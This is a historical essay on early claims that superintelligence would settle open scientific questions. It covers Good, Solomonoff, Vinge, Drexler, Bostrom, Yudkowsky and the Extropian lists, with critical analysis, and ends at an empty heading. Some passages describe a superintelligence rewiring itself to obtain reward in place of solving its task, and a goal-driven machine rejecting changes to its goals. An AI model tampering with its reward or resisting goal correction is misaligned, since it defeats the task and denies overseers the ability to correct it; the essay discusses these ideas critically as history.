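# Early beliefs that superintelligence could settle open scientific questions

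## The idea, its first statements and the people who took it up

From about 1960, a few mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers argued that people would one day build machines that think better than humans, and that these machines would answer open scientific questions. The idea moved into popular books in the 1980s and onto electronic mailing lists in the 1990s, where programmers, philosophers and science fiction readers argued over what the machines would discover and how soon. Despite their many disagreements, most of them assumed that what science lacked most was intelligence. This is debatable, because scientists also have to grow cells, run trials, point telescopes and wait for results.

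### The terms

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. In his 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included scientific creativity in the definition, along with general wisdom and social skills. A superintelligence in his sense is therefore better than any scientist at the creative part of science. No definition can establish how much evidence it would need before its ideas could count as knowledge.

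The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) to describe a rapid chain of improvement that begins once a machine can design better machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe the result as systems far more capable than all of biological humanity. Like many writers, they treat "technological singularity" as another name for the same event. But the term "Singularity" usually carries a further claim, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that older ways of predicting the future fail once smarter-than-human minds drive progress. The view that nobody can see past the Singularity is hard to reconcile with predictions of what superintelligence will achieve, such as a cure for ageing soon afterwards.

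### Four kinds of question

"Open question" covers several very different things, and a more intelligent machine would not help equally with all of them.

A proof question is one that reasoning alone can settle. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned a computer program that had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle and its mirror image as two congruent triangles. He thought the proof was neater than anything its programmers would have come up with. To answer a proof question, a better mind needs only computing time, and other people can check its work line by line.

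An analysis question is a question about the world that existing data could answer. Johannes Kepler discovered that Mars moves in an ellipse through years of calculation on positions that Tycho Brahe had recorded. A much better analyst with the same notebooks might have needed an afternoon. But if two theories fit the data equally well, further calculation will not show which is right, although a thinker may have good reasons to bet on the simpler one.

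An observation question is one that existing data do not settle, such as whether anything lives in the ocean beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. A superintelligence could identify the most informative measurement, design a better probe and perhaps a faster rocket, and interpret the results as soon as they arrived, but someone would still have to build the spacecraft and fly it there.

A value question asks what is good or what to aim at, such as how much people alive today should give up for people not yet born. Some of the early writers treated such questions as having answers that a good enough mind could discover, much as it discovers a theorem. If they were right, superintelligence would help enormously, but otherwise it could do little more than work out the consequences of what people already want. Either way, people who disagree about a value question have no experiment or proof-checker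 to appeal to.

These examples make the line between questions that analysis can settle and questions that need new observations look clearer than it is. Before Kepler, nobody knew that Brahe's notebooks held the evidence that planets move in ellipses. For most open questions in biology or physics, nobody can say with confidence today whether the published record already contains the answer or a new measurement is needed. Much of the later disagreement about superintelligence is about how many questions fall into each group.

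### Handing the problems over

Good spent the Second World War breaking German codes at Bletchley Park. For much of the war he was Alan Turing's chief statistician, according to the documentary filmmaker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Codebreaking is almost purely a matter of analysis, because the codebreakers already have the intercepted messages and must infer the settings of the machine that produced them. Barrat suspects that this experience fed Good's later hopes for machines, though he grants that the connection was indirect and that Good's interest in artificial neural networks came in between.

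The earliest version of the argument dates from 1959, when I. J. Good wrote that a machine capable of designing a better machine would set off an "explosion". People would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines, and nobody would need to work any longer. Good added that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, reprints the passage.

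Good laid out the steps in a 1962 essay for an anthology of scientists' speculations. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the equivalent of the baby Newton. They educate it, teach it how it is made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. From then on, Good expected science to develop explosively, which he defined in a note as far faster than ever before. People could set the machines to work on "all the most difficult problems of science". He expected medicine and information retrieval to leap ahead month by month, and thought that human scientists might end up in a supporting role. He thought the machines could also give political and economic advice, which people would need because the end of disease would cause overpopulation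 and cheap robots would cause unemployment. He guessed the date would be 1978.

Good's forecast had medicine and information retrieval advancing at the same monthly pace. A clever machine can find the right document in a large store with what it already has, but learning whether a drug helps sick people requires giving it to them and following them for months or years. Good did not discuss who would run the trials or how long they would take.

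He conceded that he might be wrong. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, he wrote, people would have to make do with machines that were merely "fantastically useful" for searching an immense memory, and that translated languages and wrote music and poetry quickly but without much inspiration. He thought there was probably no such ceiling. An editor of the anthology was more doubtful and added a short note that may be the first published objection to the idea. The editor suggested that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. Human scientists might even keep an advantage, because they could draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's main example was psychical research, which now looks like a poor choice. The argument for a human advantage is stronger than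 that example, because it depends on access to evidence and leaves open how well the machine can reason.

Good's 1965 paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his footnote in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. It contains the passage that later writers quote most. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Popular versions often drop this condition. For example, the quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from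 Irving John Good's* stops just before it.

The argument has two weaknesses. A machine that surpasses every human designer can design something better than a human could, but it does not follow that it can design something better than itself, or that improvements will continue at the same rate as the easy ones run out. Good also treated invention as if it were only design. He was writing about computers, where a good design is much of what an invention needs. But a new vaccine has to work in cells, and a new alloy has to withstand heat and stress, before anybody calls it an invention. The argument gives no reason to expect this testing to speed up.

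Good opened the paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Barrat reads this against the background of the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which Good thought people could escape only through better thinking. Good believed the machines would create social problems but might solve those too, along with the ones that come from "microbes and men". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. In a 1988 passage that lukeprog also reprints, the roboticist Hans Moravec made a related argument that a deadly virus or a large asteroid will arrive sooner or later, and that a bigger and more competent culture has a better chance of noticing and dealing with it. Both men saw superintelligence partly as a means of human survival, which helps to explain their urgent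 tone.

By 1982 Good had extended the hope to questions about values. Building an ethical machine seemed to require solving problems on which philosophers had made little progress in 2,500 years. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them. This order is risky because people would be relying on the machine to behave well before anyone had established what good behaviour is. The approach also assumes that the philosophical problems have solutions people would recognise when the machine produced them.

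### A scientific community made of machines

Good imagined one great machine, or several so closely connected that they amounted to one. Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the theory of how machines can learn from data, compared machines with groups of scientists. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed a series of milestones. A general theory of problem solving would be followed by a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and another that could read almost any English text and store what it learned in usable form. Next would come a machine with roughly human ability in mathematics, science and industrial work, then one with the capacity of the entire computer science community, and finally one with many times that capacity.

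The reading machine is more important than its place in the list suggests. Solomonoff observed that electronic databases around the world already held an enormous amount of information, and that a machine with useful access to it could improve its understanding of the world very quickly. This is the most defensible form of the expectation that superintelligence could settle open scientific questions, because it applies to analysis questions, where the knowledge already exists but no person has time to read it all.

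For the last steps he gave a small mathematical model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on machines. Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as money can buy new artificial members. According to the second, the price of computing falls faster the more minds are working on it. Solomonoff chose A = 0.1733, so that with a constant community of size 1 the computing power per dollar doubles every four years, as he reckoned it was then doing. Put together, the equations give

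dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and for any positive R the value of c reaches infinity in a finite time. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), that takes 4.6 years. At a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21 and a half, so even a very stingy investor delays the outcome by less than two decades. Solomonoff reckoned that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and 100 million forty years later. He started his clock at that later point and assumed spending of 10 million dollars a year, which gave him the figure of 11 years.

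He did not believe in the infinity. He noted that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped applying, and he thought these were most likely to fail in assuming that the price of computing would keep falling. He settled for a growth factor of at least 100. To convey what a scientific community a hundred times larger would do, he asked readers to suppose that relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, lasers, space travel, digital computers and other products of the previous hundred years had all arrived in a single year.

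The comparison treats discovery as proportional to the number of minds at work. Nothing in the model represents laboratories, telescopes or factories. Yet physicists arrived at quantum mechanics because measurements of light and atoms kept contradicting the older theory, and space travel took large industries as well as ideas. A hundred times as many thinkers would get more out of the same instruments, but the equations don't include how much more. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff described another real advantage, also in thinking. The parts of a single large machine would have full access to one another, whereas two human scientists exchange ideas through the narrow channel of speech. He therefore expected the machine's scientific output to rise by much more than its size.

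Solomonoff was more careful about prediction than about discovery. He expected very intelligent machines to forecast the results of social policies, but he also listed the obstacles, which few of the enthusiasts who followed him did. Better models and more computing power would reduce some of the difficulty, although one can never be sure that a little more searching would not find a better model. Other limits would remain for any intelligence. A public forecast can make itself false by changing the behaviour it describes, quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can predict, and a person can phrase a question so that the answer must be biased.

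### Designs waiting for tools

In *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler (1986) described molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which machines place molecules precisely, and he expected artificial intelligence to play a large part in developing it. He separated technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds, and thought technical AI could advance very far without social AI. He used the term "automated engineering" for software that turns a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help.

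He combined this with the idea of designing ahead. Engineers who know the relevant physical laws can design machines before anyone has the tools to build them. With automated engineering, a very large number of designs could be finished before the first molecular manufacturing machine existed, so the step from a first crude tool to an advanced industry might be short.

Drexler promised less than Good and had a better argument for it. He held that nobody can predict the content of future scientific knowledge, but that one can say a good deal about what engineers could build within known laws. Designing ahead therefore doesn't require the machine to discover new physics. It turns a large part of the problem into something close to a proof question, namely whether a given arrangement of atoms would hold together and do its job under those laws. The weakness is the assumption that the calculation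 includes everything that matters. Engineers in established fields still build prototypes because real materials behave in ways the calculation left out, and a design cannot be prototyped if the tools to build it do not exist.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, gives a similar reason for its interest in AI. If the materials and energy for a product cost only tens of cents per kilogram, design may well become the largest remaining expense. The most useful machine intelligence would then be one that does engineering and technical work, and it would not need to reproduce the full range of human thought.

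### The magazine, the lists and the institute

The people who joined these ideas together mostly met through the magazine *Extropy* and the email list that grew out of it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several members and admired the group with some unease, described it in *The Extropian Creed* (2000). Max More, a philosopher who had studied at Oxford, and his friend T. O. Morrow edited the first issue, which came out in August and September 1988 in fifty copies. The email list followed in 1991, the first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. A year later, the website absorbed the paper magazine, which by then had several thousand subscribers.

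"Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and the great majority were also radical libertarians who wanted little or no government. Goertzel traced More's outlook to Ayn Rand and Nietzsche. He thought the creed, much like a religion, offered its followers a simple, optimistic picture of the world and the company of like-minded people. He named Moravec, Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine as well-known figures behind the movement, though the list probably mixes active members with famous sympathisers. Kelly, for one, later became one of the sharpest critics of the belief that intelligence by itself solves problems.

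There is evidence that some of these people read one another's work. Moravec's *Book Review* (1986) of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* ran in *Technology Review* in October of the year the book appeared. Vinge quoted Good's argument in his 1993 essay, and Extropians took the word "Power" for a superintelligence from Vinge's novels. There is less evidence of Solomonoff's influence. Muehlhauser and Salamon cite him alongside Good and Vinge as a forerunner, but they were writing in 2012, and their citation does not show that anyone on the early list had read him.

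Most of the first subscribers' messages are unavailable because members had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and releasing them now would require permission from everyone involved. lukeprog collected the posts he could find from 1998 onward. The computer scientist Wei Dai, who put a copy of the archive online, pointed out in a comment that the archive also contains posts from 1996 and 1997. lukeprog credits the list with hundreds of discussions in which people proposed ideas that Bostrom, Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed in public.

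The groups overlapped heavily. Extropians regarded Drexler as a hero, and he was also chairman of the Foresight Institute, according to the author's note to his *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001). Yudkowsky, a self-taught young writer on the Extropian list, started his own list for "Singularitarians", and the discussions there led to the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000. He also ran the SL4 list, named after "shock level four", the top of his scale of how startling a future technology a person can contemplate calmly. Goertzel also wrote for SL4.

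The institute aimed to create what Yudkowsky called a seed AI, a program of moderate intelligence that can rewrite its own code to make itself smarter and smarter. Other Extropians were working on life extension, robotics, nanotechnology or virtual reality. Goertzel reported that Yudkowsky considered all of these the wrong place to start, and thought people should first build a mind smarter than themselves, which would work out the rest.

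## Which questions writers of the 1990s expected superintelligence to answer

In essays and list posts between 1996 and 2000, Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to solve hard problems in engineering and biology, and thought it could also find out why anything exists and what people ought to aim at. Vinge, whose fiction had converted Yudkowsky, wrote much less about what the machines would discover, because he expected their discoveries to be beyond human understanding. But he gave an argument for why they would come quickly.

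### Vinge's faster "what-ifs"

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) compared three ways of solving problems. Natural selection tries out solutions on living animals, so that "the world acts as its own simulator". People can run through possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution. Vinge expected machines to do this much faster still, leading to a future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

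Thinking faster does not by itself supply missing facts about the world. For example, a species of goat may take many generations to evolve an aversion to a poisonous berry, as the goats that like its taste die out. A herdsman who sees one goat die from eating the berry can predict that others would die too, and move the herd. His reasoning is centuries faster than natural selection, but it still depends on his having seen the first goat die. If he thought a million times faster, he could imagine a million other berries, but he would not know which were poisonous until something ate them or he had learned enough chemistry to tell.

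Vinge's argument therefore depends on how accurate the simulations are, and he wrote little about that. Natural selection acts on organisms in the real world, but a simulated result is only as reliable as the model behind it. For example, the new suspension bridge at Tacoma Narrows twisted apart in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, so repeating their calculations any number of times would not have predicted the collapse.

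Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropian list, tried to strengthen the argument in September 1998. In a message collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, he added that computer simulations would be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a person could imagine, as well as faster. His example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that examined billions of positions. But chess is unusually well suited to simulation because its rules are short and complete, so a program that follows them has a perfect model of the game. Nobody has the full rules for a liver or an economy, and adding wrong detail to a model does not make it more realistic.

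Vinge thought the quality of a mind's thinking mattered more than its speed. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He expected "strong superhumanity" to differ in the quality of its thought, although he found it hard to say how. The comparison with evolution supports only the claim that a faster mind would get through more possibilities, while Vinge's larger hopes rested on a mind that would think of better ones. Such a mind might also build accurate models from less evidence, but the comparison gives no reason to expect that.

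Vinge was more specific about what would happen without superhuman minds. If nobody could automate the design work behind better computers, he expected hardware to stop improving, because some problems have too many parts for unaided people to handle. People would enjoy a golden age that was also an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted. If superintelligence arrived, Vinge expected developments that people had thought were a million years away to come within a century, and at best he hoped for lives as long as the universe could be made to last. He did not say which theories in physics or biology would turn out to be true.

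The 1998 list discussion followed him in this. Finney and colleagues argued mainly about how fast progress would be and whether people could understand the minds behind it, and nobody named an open scientific dispute for a superintelligence to decide in any of the fifteen messages. Mitchell Porter, another member, ended the exchange with a joke that he had found out what would really happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

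### Seeing all of human knowledge at once

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* to the list in November 1996. *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1996) described the essay as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible smarter beings would be and how futile it was to discuss life after the Singularity. He still had a theory of what these beings could do.

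Two weeks later, Yudkowsky (1996) quoted the core of it in *Re: Singularity-worship*, defining smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. In a "Perceptual Transcend", each ability moves up a step, so that whatever a mind could previously invent becomes obvious and whatever it could comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect. An adult, for example, sees at once a word that a child has to spell out letter by letter. Yudkowsky thought that after one such step, a mind would take in all human knowledge at once, as a person takes in a picture.

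He likened the gap between "obvious" and "obvious in retrospect" to the difference between P and NP in computer science. A computer can quickly solve any problem in P, and can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in NP. A finished sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check but may have taken an hour to fill in. On this comparison, superintelligence should be good at questions whose answers people would recognise if shown them. These include many proof questions, and analysis questions where no single person has read both of the papers that contain the decisive facts.

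Yudkowsky claimed little certainty about the idea. He said he had invented it in about thirty seconds, and left open whether really new kinds of thought would follow. In the worst case, he supposed, all progress would be automatic, with no conscious creativity. The essay also included an argument based on doubling computer speeds, which he later called an illustration of explosive growth.

### Protein folding, computer code and the hundred words

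Writers mentioned technical problems as steps towards other goals. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the growth of a seed AI in terms of three quantities: its intelligence, the efficiency of its code and the power of its hardware. The first two can raise each other without the program learning anything new about the outside world. For better hardware, though, the program at first has to wait months for people to build new computers, until it is clever enough to improve circuit design, help with molecular-scale manufacturing or "solve the protein folding problem".

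The protein folding problem is to predict the shape a protein folds into from the sequence of smaller molecules in its chain. Yudkowsky mentioned it in half a sentence, as a way for the AI to get more computing power. It suited his purpose because much of it could be solved by reasoning. If the known laws of physics determine the shape, a sufficiently powerful calculation should reveal it, and by 1998 biologists had also measured thousands of shapes in which a clever analyst might find the pattern. Confirming a prediction still requires examining the actual protein.

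A year later, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out how people might build such a program. It proposed finishing a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. The AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". Yudkowsky's goal was to create at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe. He feared above all that molecular nanotechnology might arrive first and be used in a war that wiped out humanity.

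In the meantime he expected AI to be useful as a programming tool. He called source code the natural domain of machine intelligence, because people have a part of the brain for seeing but none for reading code, and so write programs much as a blind person might paint. He cited Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, as the best existing example of a seed AI. It had produced promising results in tasks from game-playing to computer chip design. A better reason to start with code than the one he gave is that a machine can run a program it has written and check within seconds whether it works, without an experiment outside the computer.

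Yudkowsky also argued that a machine with less experience than any one person could outthink six billion people drawing on their combined experience. A mind with more processing to spare would break each experience into finer parts and draw more general lessons from it. He wrote that an AI that has heard a hundred words but worked out the concept of a letter may be better off than six billion people who know a trillion words between them.

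This makes a real point vividly, since scientists often learn more from one good concept than from another thousand examples. But although the AI in the example can learn the alphabet from the hundred words and write down every possible string of letters, including every English word, it can't tell which strings are words or what any unfamiliar word means. However clever it is, it can't work that out from the hundred words, because they don't contain the information.

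He applied similar reasoning to physics. He wrote that a basketball in flight uses septillions of elements to do a simple integral, so a superintelligence would regard ordinary matter as a hideously wasteful computer. The integral gives the ball's path, but it can't be used to predict whether the seam will split when the ball lands. A short calculation can replace a physical event when somebody already knows which features of the event can be ignored, and people usually learn that by observing many events.

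### Why there is something rather than nothing

The largest question was why anything exists at all. Philosophers use "First Cause" for whatever explains why everything else exists and needs no cause of its own. Damien Sullivan, who argued with Yudkowsky on the list, reported that Yudkowsky believed Powers could work out the First Cause.

The problem of why anything exists does not fit well into any of the usual kinds. Every measurement is of something that already exists, so it is hard to see which observation would help. A proof would need premises that take nothing for granted yet imply that a world exists. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, noted that some physicists and philosophers hoped to do something close to this by deriving a final theory of physics from more or less logical propositions. He imagined a theory so simple and elegant that anyone who understood it would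 wonder how things could ever have been otherwise, but he asked in what sense this would be a derivation. Even a theory that allowed only one set of laws of nature might not explain why there is anything for them to govern.

Sullivan granted that Powers might solve the First Cause, but he had seen no evidence for it and called the belief religious faith. He gave two reasons for doubting that any kind of thought was permanently closed to people. The first was a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a branching tree of provable statements grows inside a square representing all truths. A newborn Power might find every branch that humans have reached obvious and quickly explore several more, but it would still be inside the square, and a broad-minded person with enough time could follow it there.

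The second reason came from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and Sullivan thought that many people can act as universal computers. Powers might be faster and remember more, but he saw this as a difference of degree, like that between a new computer and an old one, and not a difference in kind, like that between a computer and a wristwatch. He concluded that an open-minded person, given time and data, could understand anything a Power could do. He made a possible exception for the problem of existence itself.

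Yudkowsky called this "flat wrong". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves step by step through a fixed list of internal states, and he imagined a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) states can produce. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between its cells. Yudkowsky argued that a person with endless paper and time could carry out every step of the process, but could never hold all of it in mind or notice what the process was doing. Similarly, a dog could perhaps learn to push the tokens of such a machine around without understanding the program.

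He admitted that real superintelligences might seldom deal with objects of that size, so he added a second version, in which even a short program may have so many interacting properties that no human brain could form a useful description of it. He wrote that being able to follow the steps does not guarantee being able to represent a thing, notice its features, understand it or invent it.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on the general point, since there are surely things that one human brain cannot take in. But Sullivan could have answered with an observation from his own 1998 posts, that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Companies build them anyway, because language, writing, money and contracts let thousands of people each understand a part. The capacity of a single brain therefore sets no clear limit on what scientists can understand collectively. Finney made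 a related point about prediction. Butterflies know nothing of human thought, but they do well enough by avoiding large animals, and people might learn a few equally useful things about Powers.

More importantly, the reply did not address Sullivan's charge about the First Cause. Some processes are too complicated for people to understand, but it does not follow that existence has an explanation for a larger mind to find, or that such an explanation would be too complicated for people. It could just as easily be very short.

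Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who took part in the same debate, asked what limits apply to any mind. Physicists had good reason to think that no signal travels faster than light. In 1982 they had noticed that elementary quantum mechanics forbids a device for copying unknown quantum states. Mathematicians had proved that no procedure can sort all topological spaces into their types, and that an ordinary computer would take impossibly long to solve even fairly modest cases of a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A superintelligence would face these limits too. Nielsen's examples also show how much thinking can achieve without new data. The rule against quantum copying followed from physics known since the 1920s, so nobody needed an experiment to find it, but physicists took sixty years to notice it.

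### Bostrom on data, theory and intellect

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, written at the London School of Economics, Nick Bostrom proposed a new field, the philosophy of superintelligence, and put the chance of creating superintelligence within 40 years at more than half. He asked how much better a human-like mind would predict events in various fields if it ran a million times faster, how easily a superintelligence could rediscover the greatest human inventions, and how much input it would need, but he did not set out what it would discover. He also asked what data, theory and intellectual capacity each contribute in different disciplines. Many later disputes about superintelligence are about that question, and Bostrom was right to expect the answer to vary by discipline.

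Bostrom's example of a question that depended on observation was whether there had been life on Mars. NASA had announced signs of life in a Martian meteorite in 1996, but newer analyses suggested that ordinary chemistry could have produced them. Scientists were divided, and Bostrom thought people would probably have to wait for new missions to tell with confidence. He suggested no way to settle the question by analyzing the meteorite more cleverly.

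Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom reasoned from facts already known. If life is common on the roughly 10²⁰ habitable planets in the visible universe, some civilisation should have spread far enough to be noticed. None has been, so some step on the way must be very improbable. Because apes became civilised people in about two million years, a very short time in evolution, he inferred that this step was probably easy. He called the argument promising but admitted that it was not watertight. The reasoning narrowed the possibilities without settling the question, and a single discovery on Mars could still change the estimates.

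He thought some old philosophical problems might be solvable by reasoning alone. If there are correct theories of consciousness and of what makes someone the same person over time, intelligent civilisations might all come to accept them. This would have practical effects, since people who believe that a computer copy of their brain would not be them will be reluctant to become one. He also asked, but did not answer, whether all superintelligences would reach the same conclusions on important scientific and philosophical questions or disagree as much as humans do.

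Bostrom also saw promise in a less ambitious method from Robin Hanson, the economist on the Extropian list. Hanson had proposed a market in which people bet on disputed scientific claims, so that the prices would give everyone a consensus estimate of how likely each claim was. Such a market pools what people already know, but someone must still do the decisive experiment before any bets can pay out.

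A superintelligence might also be able to answer a question but have no interest in doing so. Bostrom imagined giving one a difficult physics problem and promising it pleasure as a reward. If it could rewire itself, it would see that switching on the pleasure directly was quicker, and it would ignore the problem. He proposed making solving the problem the machine's final goal instead. It would then have no reason to tamper with itself, because neither feeling pleased nor falsely believing it had succeeded would solve the problem.

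### Whether a smarter mind would know what is good

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky thought that people should not choose a superintelligent machine's final goal. He believed a sufficiently intelligent mind would find the right one.

Yudkowsky's argument began with how minds handle goals. In his December 1996 post, someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow his nose, and blows his nose to stop an itch. Each goal takes its value from the next, so if a tissue is already within reach, the walk becomes pointless. At the end of such chains, he argued, people find goals that evolution or their upbringing gave them without any justification. A mind that questioned everything would go on to ask whether some goal justifies itself. Yudkowsky called such a goal the Meaning of Life, and in another post of the *Re: Singularity-worship* thread he described it as "the ethical equivalent of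 the First Cause". He reasoned that because it would depend on no other goal, it would not depend on who held it either, and so would apply to every mind, much as an explanation of consciousness must.

He could not work out what the goal was, but by 1998 he was arguing that superintelligences would be better than people at discovering the ultimate good, more likely to act on it and better able to bring it about. He concluded that until someone knows the final goal, the sensible provisional goal is to create superintelligence. He called this the Interim Meaning of Life. If there were a sound argument against the Singularity, he added, the superintelligences would discover that too and act accordingly.

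What if nothing has any value? Yudkowsky gave this a moderate probability, and expected a machine that became certain of it simply to fall inactive. He thought people could leave the possibility out of their plans, because if nothing matters then it does not matter what they do. The reasoning can be written as a sum. Let p be the probability that some goal has objective value, and G the gain from having a superintelligence find and pursue it. The expected gain from building one is

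pG + (1 − p) × 0 = pG

which is positive however small p may be, so long as it is not zero.

The weak point in this argument is the value of zero. Using zero is justified only if nothing of value can be lost when no goal is valuable from every point of view. Most people who doubt that morality is written into the universe still care very much whether their children live. If their loss counts as L, the machine is worth building only when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, so the decision depends heavily on the probabilities. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 1998 that if morality is arbitrary and depends on the observer, his advice could be fatally wrong. He followed it anyway because he put goals that reason might support ahead of goals that merely happen to be human.

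To explain why a machine that knew the ultimate good would pursue it, Yudkowsky argued that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that truths survive an increase in intelligence better than falsehoods do. A seed AI rewrites itself repeatedly, and each of its goals has to survive every change. In his view, the rest of the AI's knowledge supports a goal that has good reasons behind it, but nothing would restore an arbitrary goal that faded out at any stage. He gave an 85 percent chance that there is a point beyond which the rational goals are certain to win, at least for any seed AI that people could design. He also warned against programming an AI with goals that humans had chosen, such as serving humans, because it might come to attach other meanings to the words.

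Other members of the list quickly attacked the idea of a self-justifying goal. In a reply of 11 December 1996, Yudkowsky quoted Eric Watt Forste, who held that the term was empty. Forste argued that justification is a relation between two different things, and that if anything can justify itself then everything can. The second claim goes too far, because some things might justify themselves while others do not, just as some people admire themselves and others do not. But the first is a serious difficulty, because a goal that is justified only by itself has no independent support. Another critic complained that on Yudkowsky's account the universe exists for the same reason as Santa Claus. In his *Re: Singularity-worship* message of 9 December, Yudkowsky (1996) replied that he had only been trying to give the term a definite meaning, and that he did not think the First Cause worked that way.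 He asked to put off the remaining philosophical questions for six months. By 1998 his best candidate for an objectively valuable thing was the experience of pleasure, though he said he did not have the vaguest idea what the final goal would be.

Bostrom's objection would hold even if there were an objective good. In the 1998 debate, he denied that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel against its original purpose and adopt a worthier one. He argued that such a tendency was at most a feature of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly want only to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one like that.

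His physics example suggests why the bench-builder would not change its goal. When it considers rewriting itself, it predicts what the new version would do. A version with justice as its goal would build fewer benches, so it rejects the change. It could read all of moral philosophy, and even agree that benches are a poor thing to live for, without acquiring any reason that moves it. A goal that governs which changes the machine makes to itself may be very hard to dislodge, although Yudkowsky had assumed that a goal without a justification is fragile. Bostrom's argument depends on the machine having a definite goal and controlling its own revisions. An early, muddled program might well drift, but nothing makes it likely to drift towards the good.

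### How Yudkowsky gave the argument up

Yudkowsky (1998) made the first correction in September 1998, when he told the list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he had got "large chunks" of *Staring into the Singularity* wrong. In 1996 he had been sure that the Powers would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become one of them. He now found it suspicious that his philosophy had agreed so well with his wishes. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for their atoms, perhaps simply for efficiency.

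This changed what he expected to happen but not his advice. He wrote that his commitment would be much the same whether the probabilities of the dark outcomes were 0 or 90 percent. He could say so because a small p was enough in the sum above. This also made the reasoning dangerous, because no evidence about the likely fate of humanity could have changed the conclusion.

He later abandoned the premise as well. By 2001 he was working on how to design an AI whose goals would be friendly to people, which would have been unnecessary if intelligence led to the right goals by itself. In autobiographical essays in 2008, he treated his earlier reasoning as a serious mistake. He had come to hold a view close to Bostrom's, that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goals its makers gave it, including any they gave it by accident.

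## The 1998 debate over how fast answers would come

In September 1998, Robin Hanson ran a debate about the Singularity on the Extropian list. That same month, Yudkowsky told the list that he had got much of *Staring into the Singularity* wrong. People had been talking about the Singularity for years, but Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that the talk ranged too widely for anyone to examine it critically. He asked 34 people, including himself, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and anyone could join in on the list from 6 to 20 September.

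Drexler, Good, Moravec and Kelly were among those who sent no comment. Hanson had invited two other economists, Brad De Long and Hal Varian, but neither commented, so he had to argue the economics almost alone.

He soon decided that the main disagreement was about time. In a 7 September message in *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people would put few limits on what humanity's descendants might achieve in a billion years of improving their technology. But Vinge expected changes on that scale within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson thought this was a radical claim and that Vinge had offered no analysis to support it.

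### The four-year sum

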